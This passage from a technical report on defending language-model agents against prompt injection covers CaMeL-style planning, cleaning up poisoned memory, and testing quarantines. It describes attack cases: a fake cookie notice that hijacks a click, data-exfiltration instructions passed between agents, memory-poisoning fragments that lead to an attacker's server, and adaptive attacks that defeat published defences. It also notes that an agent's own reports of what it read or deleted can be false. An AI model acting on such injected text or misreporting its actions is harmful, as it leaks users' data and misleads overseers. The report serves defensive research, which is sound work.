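Another solution is to plan for every likely answer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) applies this to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a branching program in advance, and a reader looks at the screen and reports whether a condition holds. Plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, this design kept up to 57 per cent of the performance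 of leading models.

An attacker can still influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues built an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. They tried two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model to verify the reader's answer, but their attacks exposed weaknesses in both. Policies are hard to write here because a click, unlike a call to `send_email`, has no fixed meaning.

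The purchasing agent's tools have clear meanings, so its builder has an easier problem. If the plan is "order when the price is below £20, otherwise ask the user", a false price in vendor.md can determine which branch runs. The plan is safe only if the user would accept either branch regardless of what is on the page, for example because the order is small and goes to an approved supplier. If the request is to follow whatever instructions are in vendor.md, no branch can meet this condition, and the runtime should refuse the request.

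### Passing the answer to another agent

An answer that is harmless while stored in a variable can become dangerous when one agent sends it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had its reader summarise the result, and asked a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

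The coordinator's planner never received that instruction. But the coordinator inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner read the attacker's instruction and added the email to its plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each request into an instruction and data. The receiving planner reads only the instruction, which the interpreter rejects if it depends on any tool's output. The data stays in variables with its tags. In their benchmark, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the split requests. Every attack that succeeded against the individually protected agents used the route between agents. Splitting requests reduced the success rate on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on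 average.

### Side channels and cost

The interpreter can also leak information through signals that it doesn't tag. When a CaMeL program fails, ordinary code outside the interpreter prompts the planner to try again. Garby and colleagues show that whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce such leaks, but without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues' agent instead debugs its program on invented data and runs it on the real data only after it works.

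They also found that CaMeL could lose a tag when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer string. A builder should test for this, because text from vendor.md would then pass every policy as trusted.

Refused tool calls can also leak private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes software-checked proofs about a two-model agent that handles private notes. An attacker who could see the arguments of refused calls could learn about the notes, but one who saw only the name of the refused tool learned nothing about them. Operators should keep these arguments out of any log or message that outsiders can read.

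A second model also costs money. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did with an undefended agent. Nikolić and colleagues' design cost between 1.05 and 1.84 times as much as an undefended agent, though about 15 per cent of tasks became cheaper because the agent had less clutter to read. They expect the cost to fall as models improve. A quarantine can limit the cost by using the reader only for flagged sources, whereas CaMeL applies its restrictions to every request.

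### Closing the direct route

Eisenach and colleagues warn that their reader is useless if the agent also fetches the page itself. This could easily happen in L3M, because a program that an agent writes can use only permissions the agent already has. If the program can fetch a bug report, the agent probably can too.

A quarantine should give the agent and the isolated reader different permissions. A service running in a separate process from the agent can open vendor.md, run the reader and return the typed answer, while the file tool, shell and memory system block the agent from reading the text. The agent may choose a question and one of the permitted return types, but it should not be able to change the service's code or add free text as a return type.

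## Cleaning up copies, summaries and memories made before the flag

Blocking vendor.md at 10:00 does not remove the 09:50 summary from memory or stop the session that read the page at 09:40, so when a flag comes late, the runtime has to clean up after earlier reads as well as block new ones.

### The order of the clean-up

1. Stop every session that has read the source, including sub-agents and scheduled tasks.
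2. Use the runtime's records to find everything made from the source, then everything made from that.
3. Withhold all of it from the agent.
4. Rebuild whatever the agent still needs from inputs that the source did not influence.
5. Check that none of the withheld material comes back.

The runtime has to stop affected sessions before it searches for old copies, because a running session can save new ones that the search would miss. Some agents save their memories when a session ends, so the runtime has to end these sessions without the usual save. The user can continue in a new session that starts from their own messages.

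Withholding comes before rebuilding because the model that writes a new summary might otherwise retrieve the old one and copy from it.

### Drawing the provenance graph

*From Agent Traces to Trust* represents an agent's run as a graph. The nodes are pieces of data and the agent's steps, and the edges record how they are related. For a clean-up, the useful edges lead from each piece of data to whatever a model or program made from it.

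Suppose the agent also copied vendor.md to supplier-notes.md at 09:55. A second session retrieved the 09:50 summary at 09:56 and wrote a draft order at 09:58.

| Object | Time | Made from | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery preferences in memory | 09:30 | The user's message, in the first session | Keep |
| vendor.md | 09:40 | The supplier's web page | Block |
| First session's context | From 09:40 | The user's messages and vendor.md | Stop the session |
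| Summary in memory | 09:50 | First session's context | Withhold and rebuild |
| supplier-notes.md | 09:55 | vendor.md | Withhold |
| Second session's context | From 09:56 | A new request and the summary | Stop the session |
| Draft order | 09:58 | Second session's context | Withhold and rebuild |

One edge leads from vendor.md to supplier-notes.md, and another leads from vendor.md to the first session. A path runs from the first session through the summary and the second session to the draft order. The delivery preferences are not on any of these paths, because the first session saved them before it read the page.

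An object is a descendant if at least one of its parents is the flagged source or another descendant. The runtime applies this rule repeatedly until it finds no new objects. A search for objects made directly from vendor.md would miss the draft order, which is four edges away and may not mention the file.

As with labels within a session, the rule covers everything the first session wrote after 09:40, so it withholds some harmless notes that the runtime then has to rebuild.

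### What the runtime must log beforehand

The runtime can draw this graph at 10:00 only if it has been logging the following since before 09:40:

- an identifier and version number for every source, file and memory record
- every item that entered each context, and when, including retrieved memories and start-up files
- the session or command behind each write, and the earlier version if the write replaced one
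- the files that each shell command could read and the files it created
- the user's messages and the tool results in their original form, as material for rebuilding
- messages, orders and other actions that reached the outside world

Retrievals are easy to leave out of the graph because searching memory changes nothing. Without a record of the 09:56 retrieval, the graph ends at the summary and the draft order looks untainted. Updates need to be tracked as carefully as new records. The memory system A-MEM, for example, can revise an existing note when a related one arrives, so a note written before 09:40 could later gain some of the supplier's text.

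The runtime should write this log itself and keep it where the agent cannot edit it. Otherwise, a hijacked session could delete the edge that leads to its own notes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found that the systems it surveyed seldom reported protections that would reveal such tampering.

If the log has gaps, the runtime can still search for text that closely matches vendor.md, but this misses paraphrases. It can also treat as suspect everything written after 09:40 by a session that could have read the file or anything derived from it. That may cover so much that it is simpler to restore the whole memory to an earlier state.

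### How hostile text spreads through memory

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single piece of hostile text through five memory systems. They placed it in one tool result in an agent's first session, then gave the agent more tasks, each in a fresh session so that the text could return only through memory. The main test used 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. They used a model to check whether each retrieved record contained the hostile text, a reworded version or a fragment of it.

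The researchers call the two ways the text can return persistence and propagation. In persistence, a later session retrieves a record that the first session wrote or changed, such as the purchasing agent's 09:50 summary. In propagation, it retrieves a record that some later session wrote the text into. This would happen if the second session also saved a memory of its draft order and that memory were later retrieved.

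In the table, the last three columns divide up the sessions that retrieved hostile text.

| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieved the text | From original records only | From new records only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 31.7% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 81.9% | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 77.3% | 1.7% | 21.0% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 78.1% | 0.9% | 21.0% |
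| Memora | 86.2% | 62.4% | 6.6% | 31.1% |

Most of the retrievals happened only because the original records were still stored, but 18 to 40 per cent, depending on the system, involved new records. If an operator had withheld only the original records just before those retrievals, the text would still have reached the agent. Removing the original records earlier would have worked better, because it would also have prevented some of the new records from being created.

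Yang and colleagues then had a model refine the hostile text for each memory system, after which new records were involved in 37 to 63 per cent of the retrievals. Builders should therefore expect more descendants if the attacker is capable.

These figures may understate how much text spreads in practice. The researchers left retrieved memories out of what each session saved to avoid automatically copying old records into new ones, as a runtime that saves whole transcripts would. Retrieving the text did not always cause harm, though. With the unrefined text, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in about a quarter of the sessions that retrieved it, or 14 per cent on Mem0.

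The study also found routes that a filter on search results could miss. Letta supplies a block of core memory to every session without a search. In longer sequences of mixed tasks, it still supplied hostile text in more than half of the sessions more than 30 tasks later. In one Memora run, the search returned only harmless facts, but Memora also added the hostile record to the context because it was linked to one of them. The runtime should therefore check the complete set of memories just before they enter the context.

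### Purging by source

A graph shows which records descend from a source, but it is simpler to store a source with each record and remove every record whose source is untrusted. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory operations that includes a source field, and tests whether the field helps to clean a poisoned store.

The test plants 30 hostile entries in a memory store. They belong to five classes, called direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. Seven recovery procedures then try to clean the store, and each receives a score based on three quantities between 0 and 1:

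- eradication (E), for removing hostile entries
- retained utility (U), for keeping the store useful
- resistance to re-emergence (R), for keeping hostile material from coming back

The score is the harmonic mean of the first two, multiplied by the third:

```
score = (2 × E × U / (E + U)) × R
```

Munirathinam reports the final scores without these components, so the values below are invented. Suppose a procedure has an eradication of 0.9, a retained utility of 0.6 and a resistance of 0.5. The harmonic mean of the first two is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.72, and multiplying by the resistance gives a score of 0.36. The score is zero if either eradication or retained utility is zero, so a procedure gets no credit for doing nothing or for wiping the store.

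Purging by untrusted source scored 0.64, the best of the seven. It removed four of the five classes but none of the entangled entries, which are genuine memories from a trusted source with a hostile instruction embedded in them. The purge misses these entries because their source is trusted, and deleting them would also destroy the genuine facts. Every automatic method that avoided deleting genuine facts failed on this class. When an entry from a trusted source looks suspicious, Munirathinam's recovery tool instead hides it until a person has reviewed it. A future method might cut out the hostile sentence and keep the rest.

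A procedure that looked for anomalies in the content scored only 0.036. Its detectors, taken from OWASP Agent Memory Guard, look for typical injection phrases and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible false statements. Other ways of examining content might do better.

Munirathinam designed the format, the recovery tool and the benchmark, and acknowledges that this makes the test a self-evaluation. The test also used only one store. The ranking is plausible, because a source field does not depend on how convincing a false statement is, but the test gives little reason to expect a score of 0.64 elsewhere.

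The method also depends on what the source field contains. If the purchasing agent saved its 09:50 summary with itself as the source, purging entries from untrusted sources would leave it in place. The runtime should fill in the field from its own log and list every source that was in the context, including vendor.md.

### Asking the agent to repair its own memory

An operator could also ask the agent to find and correct bad memories. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 310 cases. In one example, a supplier's PDF contains a temporary payment procedure that expires on 30 June. The agent saves the procedure but leaves out the date, so in July it may send a payment to an obsolete account.

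Each case has up to three stages. In the first, the agent encounters hostile content during an ordinary task and may save it to memory. If it does, the researchers make two copies of the poisoned memory, one to test whether a later task leads to harm and the other to test repair, so neither test affects the other. The repair request is the same in every case and does not identify the bad memory. A repair succeeds only if the agent removes or neutralises the hostile content and preserves the meaning of every useful memory on the case's list.

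The researchers tested 24 combinations of two agent runtimes, four memory systems and three models. On average, hostile content persisted in 84.2 per cent of cases. The repair results for those cases were:

| Result of the repair | Average share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| Hostile content removed or neutralised | 86.3% |
| All required useful memories preserved | 62.5% |
| Both | 56.1% |

In about 30 per cent of poisoned cases, the agent dealt with the hostile content but lost or damaged something useful. An operator who checked only whether the bad memory was gone would count these repairs as successes.

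Repair rates varied greatly between set-ups. With the A-MEM memory system and GPT-5.5, agents repaired 93.3 per cent of poisoned cases on the OpenClaw runtime and 24.0 per cent on Hermes. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per set-up, and a model judged most of the results, agreeing with two human annotators on about 91 per cent of a sample. Small differences therefore mean little, but the 69-point gap is too large to dismiss.

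A runtime applying a quarantine has more information than these agents had, because the scanner has flagged vendor.md and the log shows which records were derived from it. Trusted code can withhold those records without asking a model to find them. A model may still help rebuild the useful parts, but it should work in a new session, because a model with the page already in its context could copy the attacker's text into the repaired version.

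### Rebuilding selected records or rolling everything back

Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* describes a procedure that traces a source's descendants and rebuilds them. Every stored object lists its parents. Once someone identifies the suspicious sources, the runtime withdraws all their descendants. It then repeats the steps that wrote those records, leaving out the hostile inputs or replacing them with clean ones. If it cannot do this safely, it restores an earlier checkpoint of the memory and repeats everything that followed.

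Uyar compared several methods on eight chains of tasks, using a rule-based program in place of a language model. The table shows the results for attacks with explicit instructions, on a memory that stores separate records and retrieves them by search.

| Method | Attack still works | Later questions about useful memories answered correctly | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Yes | 0% | 8 |
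| Delete the source, reset everything, or withdraw descendants only | No | 0% | 8 |
| Roll back and repeat | No | 75% | 17 |
| Withdraw descendants and rebuild | No | 75% | 9 |

The agent made eight calls without a recovery. Selective rebuilding added one call, and rollback added nine. Withdrawing the descendants was enough to stop the attack, but the runtime then had to rebuild the useful memories to keep them.

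The advantage disappeared when the memory was a rolling summary, which the agent updates as it works. The procedure classified selective rebuilding as unsafe and rolled back every time, which took the full 17 calls. A builder who wants repairs to take fewer calls should therefore store separate records with separate parents instead of one continuous summary.

Uyar also ran two of the chains three times each with a real model, Qwen2.5-14B. The attack continued in all six runs without recovery and stopped in all six runs with selective rebuilding. In the travel chain, the hostile file told the agent to use a restricted document for future reimbursement questions. The runtime withdrew four records and repeated two writes. The agent then returned to the public policy and still remembered a useful fact about reimbursement. The test was small and used cases where the method worked best, but it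 shows the whole procedure working with a real model.

Uyar argues that the rebuilt memory is free of the attacker's influence if the log is complete, the list of suspicious sources includes every compromised one, all influence between sessions passes through logged objects, and repeating a step with the same inputs gives the same result. The last condition may matter least in practice. A language model might word a rebuilt summary differently each time, but no version can repeat the supplier's page if the page did not influence the inputs.

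An input can be tainted even if it contains no text from the flagged file. Suppose vendor.md told the agent to open a second web page. The agent opened that page only because of the attacker, so the runtime should leave it out of the clean inputs. Similarly, the user may have written "use the new account you mentioned" after reading the agent's answer. The message is genuine, but the account comes from the attacker. The safest inputs are those from before 09:40, and a person should review later ones.

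Rollback depends less on the graph because it discards everything after a chosen time. If the runtime acts at 10:00, the purchasing agent could return to its memory from 09:39 and lose only 21 minutes of work. If the scanner had taken three weeks to flag the page, rollback would remove three weeks of memories from every session that shared the store. Rollback also fails if the operator chooses a checkpoint that is already contaminated. It is the better choice when the log has gaps and the page was flagged soon after the agent read it. If the flag came much later and the log is complete, selective removal is better.

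*ChronoMem* (2026) applies version control to agent memory, and *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) uses recorded dependencies to guide rollback.

Neither method can undo an email or an order that has already gone out, and Uyar excludes such actions from the procedure. But the runtime can use its log to list every message, payment and outside change made by the stopped sessions, and give the list to someone who can contact the recipients.

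### Checks when writing and when reading

Checking each memory before the agent saves it may not remove the need for clean-ups, because such a check can miss attacks. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,227 cases, including attacks split across records that are each harmless alone. In one example, the first record describes a company's two deployment environments, the second describes the new one as faster, and the third contains the new one's address. Each is plausible, but together they direct the agent to a server that the attacker controls.

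The researchers compared defences on these split attacks, on attacks that use a single false record, and on dormant records that take effect only in a particular situation, such as a month-end report. The table shows how often the agent gave the response the attacker wanted.

| Defence | When it acts | Single record | Split between records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
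| Consistency check | Writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Weighting by source reliability | Reading | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Combination that also filters anomalies | Writing and reading | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The write-time check stopped most of the single false records and cut the success of split attacks by more than half. Weighting by source did slightly better on split attacks but barely affected the other two kinds. This is probably because a split attack needs all its fragments, so leaving out one can break it. When write-time defences let the fragments through and the agent retrieved all of them, they changed its response in 83.6 per cent of cases.

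The combination worked best in every column and reduced accuracy on clean tasks by less than one percentage point. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) also pairs a policy on what an agent may save with a screen on what it retrieves, and reports that the GhostWriter attack succeeded much less often.

Gao and colleagues did not test late flags, which arrive after the write check has run. Only a check at read time can use these flags, and only if the summary links to its source. The runtime should therefore record where each memory came from when it writes the memory, even if the write check finds nothing wrong.

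Tracing descendants also works on fragments that all come from vendor.md, because it withholds them whatever their content. If the attacker spread the fragments over three websites and the scanner flagged only one, the fragments from the other two would stay in memory. Reviewing other records from the same supplier would be sensible because the attacker could replace the missing fragment later.

### Deleting records or keeping them for audit

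Deleting the 09:50 summary prevents a later settings change from returning it to the agent. But investigators may need the text to find out what the attacker wanted and which orders to cancel. The scanner may also have been wrong, and then the user will want the summary back. If the runtime deletes the record along with its entry in the graph, it loses the path to the second session and the draft order. It should therefore trace the summary's descendants before it deletes anything.

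The recovery tool in *memorywire* hides records by default and can restore them. It can also preview its changes before making them. A separate option deletes records permanently, for cases such as requests under data protection law.

It is safer to move withheld records to an archive that the agent's account cannot read, because changing one setting brought revoked records back in Shen and colleagues' trials. If the law requires permanent deletion, the runtime can erase the text and keep an entry with the record's identifier, its parents and children, and the time and reason for the deletion. The text also has to be removed from search indexes and caches.

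*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes DREAM, a method that probes an agent's memory for poisoned records and gradually reduces their influence while reinforcing useful ones. This could help when nobody knows which records are bad. But once the runtime has identified a descendant of vendor.md, there is no reason to leave it partly active while its influence declines.

### Checking that nothing returns

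An agent's statement that it has deleted a memory is weak evidence that the memory is gone, and so is a delete command that finishes without an error. Chen and colleagues judged repairs by comparing the contents of the store before and after, and ignored the agent's claims. Munirathinam found that deletion by identifier had no effect on the memory system Cognee, because Cognee doesn't expose its record identifiers to outside software. A command can also match too many records, as on Mem0, Letta and Cognee, where a command to expire old records matched every record if its conditions were empty.

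After a clean-up, trusted code should look for each withheld record in the store itself. It should then repeat the searches that used to return the summary and inspect everything the runtime would put in the context, including core memory and linked records. It should check again after any background job that merges or rewrites memories, since the job may have started from an old copy.

If an administrator restores the memory store from a backup made at 09:55, the summary returns without a flag. The runtime should keep its list of withheld records outside the store and reapply it after every restoration, before any agent can search the restored memory.

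## Testing a quarantine and stating how far it holds

After a clean-up, the purchasing agent's operator needs to know whether any of the supplier's text can still reach the model. The most direct test is to put a harmless, unique string in a flagged source and search for it in the requests the runtime sends to the model. If the string appears, the quarantine has failed to block an exposed read, whatever the agent does next.

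### The planted-string test

1. Write a harmless file that resembles vendor.md and put a long random string in it. Use a different string for each copy, record and session, so that a match identifies the object it came from.
2. Before flagging the file, run a task that reads it and check that the string appears in the log. If it doesn't, the log is incomplete and the test cannot detect a leak.
3. Flag the file through the interface that the scanner uses, then start a new session, because the old one still contains the text.
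4. Give the agent ordinary tasks that tempt it to read the file, such as "Compare the delivery terms in every supplier file".
5. Log every request to every model exactly as the runtime sends it. Include sub-agents and any model that summarises the conversation.
6. Search the log for the string, after decoding common encodings and joining text that the runtime split between messages.
7. Record whether the runtime blocked an attempt or the agent never made one.

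*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of how to trace agents to their owners, used a fresh random identifier for each placement in every session. Its ten kinds of placement included page comments, cookies and file names. A tester should also vary the string's position within the file. If a tool returns only the first 50 lines of a longer file, a tester who puts the string only in the last line will miss the leak.

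The seventh step matters because a route the agent never tried provides no evidence about the quarantine. To guarantee an attempt, the tester can replace the model with a short script that always requests the chosen tool call, and leave the rest of the runtime unchanged. Trials with the real model are still necessary because an agent may find a route the tester didn't list.

If the quarantine includes an isolated reader, that reader's requests will contain the string by design, so the tester should check the reader's answers instead. A text search misses a string inside a screenshot or in earlier messages that the model's provider stores and adds to each request. In both cases the tester needs another record of what the model received.

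### Why the agent's own report is not evidence

Asking the agent whether it read vendor.md would be quicker but less reliable, because the model generates its answer from its context. The model may have received the file and fail to mention it, or it may guess the supplier's terms after the runtime refuses the read and claim to have read them. If the file did get through, the attacker's text may have led the model to deny reading it.

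Zhang and colleagues disregard a model's claim that an action is safe or approved, and a tester should also disregard its claims about what it has read. Even a refusal is ambiguous. When Copilot replied that it could not disclose a labelled message, this didn't show whether the message's contents had reached the model.

### Finding paraphrases

A match is strong evidence of a leak, but no match is weaker evidence that nothing leaked. A summary would probably leave out a random string, so the 09:50 summary could enter the context undetected. Shen and colleagues had a similar problem because some memory systems reword what they store. Where a store gave no status for a record, they counted it as the old policy if it contained at least 30 per cent of that policy's main words and if this overlap was at least 15 percentage points higher than its overlap with the new policy.

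To detect exposure through summaries, a tester can plant unusual facts alongside the string, such as a minimum order of 37 boxes and a delivery window that opens at 14:10. A useful summary would probably keep at least one of them. The tester can search the log for these facts and ask the agent questions it could answer only if it knew them. A correct answer shows exposure, though a wrong one doesn't rule it out. A log of which records entered each context is better evidence if it covers every route, because it doesn't depend on wording.

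### A matrix of 36 cells

The tester should try to read and edit the original, a copy and a summary by each of the six routes, which makes 36 combinations. The tester saves all three forms both as files and as memory records, so that there is something to find by every route. A read fails the test if it exposes flagged text. An edit fails the test if the tool's reply exposes flagged text, even in an error message, or if the edit clears the flag.

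Suppose the purchasing agent has a hook that checks paths and hashes, a sandbox with a list of blocked paths, and a filter on its memory. Each cell in this table shows how many of ten attempts failed, using invented results.

| Route | Read original | Read copy | Read summary | Edit original | Edit copy | Edit summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shell command | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
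| Script the agent wrote | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Local tool server | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sub-agent's file tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two open cells have the same cause: the copy's path is missing from the sandbox's list, so a script can open it.

Across all 36 cells, the quarantine failed in 20 of 360 attempts, or 5.6 per cent. It never works when a script opens the copy, and an agent could easily write such a script to compare suppliers' terms. An operator who saw only the average might miss this and conclude that the quarantine works about 94 per cent of the time. The average also depends on which routes the tester includes. Adding six fully blocked routes would halve it to 2.8 per cent, even though a script could still read the copy.

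The results should therefore list every open cell, with its failure rate, and every cell the tester could not test. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread behind an average in its tests of defences against prompt injection. When the text classifier PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini, the paper's attacks succeeded in 28.0 per cent of cases overall. The rate was 17.3 per cent when the user's request specified the action and all its details, and 54.2 per cent when the request left the choice of action to outside content.

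### Four separate measures

| Measure | Definition | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | Share of attempts that put flagged material before a model that decides actions | The quarantine |
| Harmful-action rate given exposure | Share of exposed trials in which the agent takes the harmful action | The model and the hostile text |
| False-refusal rate | Share of legitimate operations that the runtime refuses | The flags and the matching rules |
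| Task completion | Share of ordinary tasks that the agent finishes correctly, with and without the quarantine | The whole system |

If the agent never takes the harmful action without exposure, the overall harmful-action rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the harmful-action rate given exposure. A low overall rate can therefore come from a good quarantine or from a model that ignored the hostile text. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 trials on each of two systems:

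| System | Exposed trials | Harmful actions | Harmful-action rate given exposure | Overall harmful-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 2% |
| B | 50 | 20 | 40% | 2% |

The overall rates are equal, but system A's quarantine blocks nothing. If both systems used a model that acts on hostile text 60 per cent of the time, the overall rate would rise to 60 per cent on A and 3 per cent on B.

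Published tests include real cases like system A. In Shen and colleagues' scenario about compliance logs, the two unfiltered stores always returned the revoked policy, yet no agent deleted the logs in 180 trials. A tester who counted only deletions would have given these stores the same score as a perfect filter. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a standard attack on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in only 0.3 per cent of cases, so almost any defence would have looked good on that model.

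*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports no successful attacks on AgentDojo's office tasks, even without a defence. In a representative run, the planted text reached the model, which ignored it.

Decoy tools, like those that Shen and colleagues used, let a tester measure harmful actions without risk.

Tests should count false refusals, such as those Zhang and colleagues recorded for AGATE, separately from failed tasks, because an agent can sometimes work around a refusal. Tasks can also fail without an explicit refusal. Ma and colleagues report that PIGuard and a similar filter removed harmless content that agents needed, which cut task completion by a quarter to a half on every model.

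Narisetty and colleagues also recommend measuring how often a defence asks the user for approval, because a system could otherwise score well by passing every difficult decision to a person.

### What zero failures can show

A test with no failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

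```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

For large n this is close to 3/n. A bound below 1 per cent takes 299 independent trials without a failure.

The result depends on what counts as an independent trial. Shen and colleagues' retrieval filter allowed no unsafe actions in 1,620 trials, which covered nine scenarios, nine models and two memory systems, with ten trials of each combination. They do not give confidence intervals for these totals. Applying the formula to their counts gives three very different bounds:

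| Independent unit | Number | Upper bound | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 1,620 | 0.18% | The average failure rate if someone repeats the same combinations |
| Combination of scenario, model and system | 162 | 1.8% | The share of new, similar combinations that would fail |
| Scenario | 9 | 28% | The share of new, similar scenarios that would fail |

The shortcut 3/n gives 0.19 and 1.9 per cent for the first two rows, but it is too rough for the third.

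The first bound suits someone who will reuse the same scenarios, models and stores. It provides little information about new situations, because repeated trials of one combination of these tend to have the same result. Shen and colleagues report that most combinations were either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that treating repeated answers to one question as independent understates the error.

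The second bound would support a claim about new combinations if the 162 tested ones were unrelated. But each scenario appears in 18 of them, so a weakness in how the filter handles one scenario could affect all 18. The third bound avoids this problem by counting each scenario once, but it assumes the nine scenarios are a random sample, and the researchers wrote them by hand.

Statisticians can also allow for trials that are partly alike. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a group and ρ measures their similarity, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent trials they are equivalent to. With 180 trials per scenario and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 90.5, so 1,620 trials are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. The upper bound is then roughly 15 per cent.

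The tester cannot estimate ρ from a run of zeros, because every group looks the same, and has to use another source, such as trials with the quarantine switched off. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a similar use of pilot data on a mathematics benchmark. When 100 problems came from only ten templates, ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Widening them with a ρ estimated from other questions brought coverage close to 95 per cent. Qiu tested average scores, so the result supports the general approach but not the 15 per cent figure.

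The usual normal approximation doesn't work with zero failures, because it gives an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. It also notes that exact binomial intervals, like the bounds above, assume independence.

Repeating the same attempt to read quarantined material often adds little. A sandbox usually returns the same result each time a program requests the same path, so ten repeats mainly show how much the model's behaviour varies. Except for faults that depend on timing, a tester with a fixed budget will learn more by testing more routes, forms and settings.

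None of these bounds covers an attacker who adapts. All three depend on future cases resembling the tested ones, but an attacker can study the defence and choose a case the tester missed. If one route is always open, an attacker who finds it can succeed every time, no matter how many trials the defence passed on other routes.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences targeted prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to obtain forbidden output. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. For one defence, the success rate rose from a reported 2 per cent on AgentDojo to 96 per cent.

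The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who defeated every scenario they were given. On a selected subset, automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

None of the 12 defences quarantined flagged sources. They relied on prompts, training, classifiers or hidden checks of a model's behaviour, so their success depended on how a model responded to hostile text. A runtime can refuse a read regardless of that response, so the study's results can't be used to predict how often a quarantine would fail. They do show how misleading it can be to test a defence against a fixed set of attacks.

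Ma and colleagues later tested ten defences, including some that enforce limits outside the model, against an automated attacker that adapted its attacks knowing only whether earlier attempts had succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every standard attack, but the adaptive attacks had a 28.0 per cent success rate. Progent, which checks tool calls against a set of permissions, held that rate to 7.7 per cent on the same model. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

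Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model. Attacks succeeded in 25.8 per cent of cases without a defence and 4.2 per cent with Progent. When the researchers adapted the attack to Progent, it succeeded in 2.6 per cent of cases. Task completion under attack fell from 45.2 per cent without a defence to 27.1 per cent with Progent. The researchers, who work for a security company, describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They warn that the low success rate of the adapted attack may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

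*RAISED* (2026) is similarly cautious about its method of training models to resist injections. It tested the method against an automated attacker that learns from its successes, but in most configurations the attacker never received any reward to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

The choice of cases can also exaggerate the effect of adaptation. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates under fixed attacks had rates of up to 50.0 per cent under adaptive ones. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks covered only 40 of those, which the researchers describe as vulnerable. Part of the increase may therefore come from easier targets.

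Attack success also depends on the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which the attack success rate rose from 4.7 per cent with one attempt to 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred.

An adaptive test of a quarantine should give human testers and automated tools full knowledge of its rules and settings, and many attempts to get past it. The test should use harmless text and decoy tools. An attempt succeeds if the planted text, or a recognisable version of it, reaches a model that decides actions, even if no harm follows. These studies measured harmful actions or forbidden output instead, so they don't show how well a quarantine would do on such a test.

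### What to require before relying on a quarantine

An operator should ask for:

- a log search that finds the planted string with the flag off and does not find it with the flag on
- a result for every route, form and operation, with open and untested cells listed separately
- a check for summaries and paraphrases that does not depend on exact wording
- all four measures, with the same agent without the quarantine as a comparison
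- the number of failures, trials and independent units, and the upper bound that follows from them
- the results of repeated attempts by people who know the design
- tests of a late flag, an unreachable flag store and a restored backup
- the versions and settings of every component in the test

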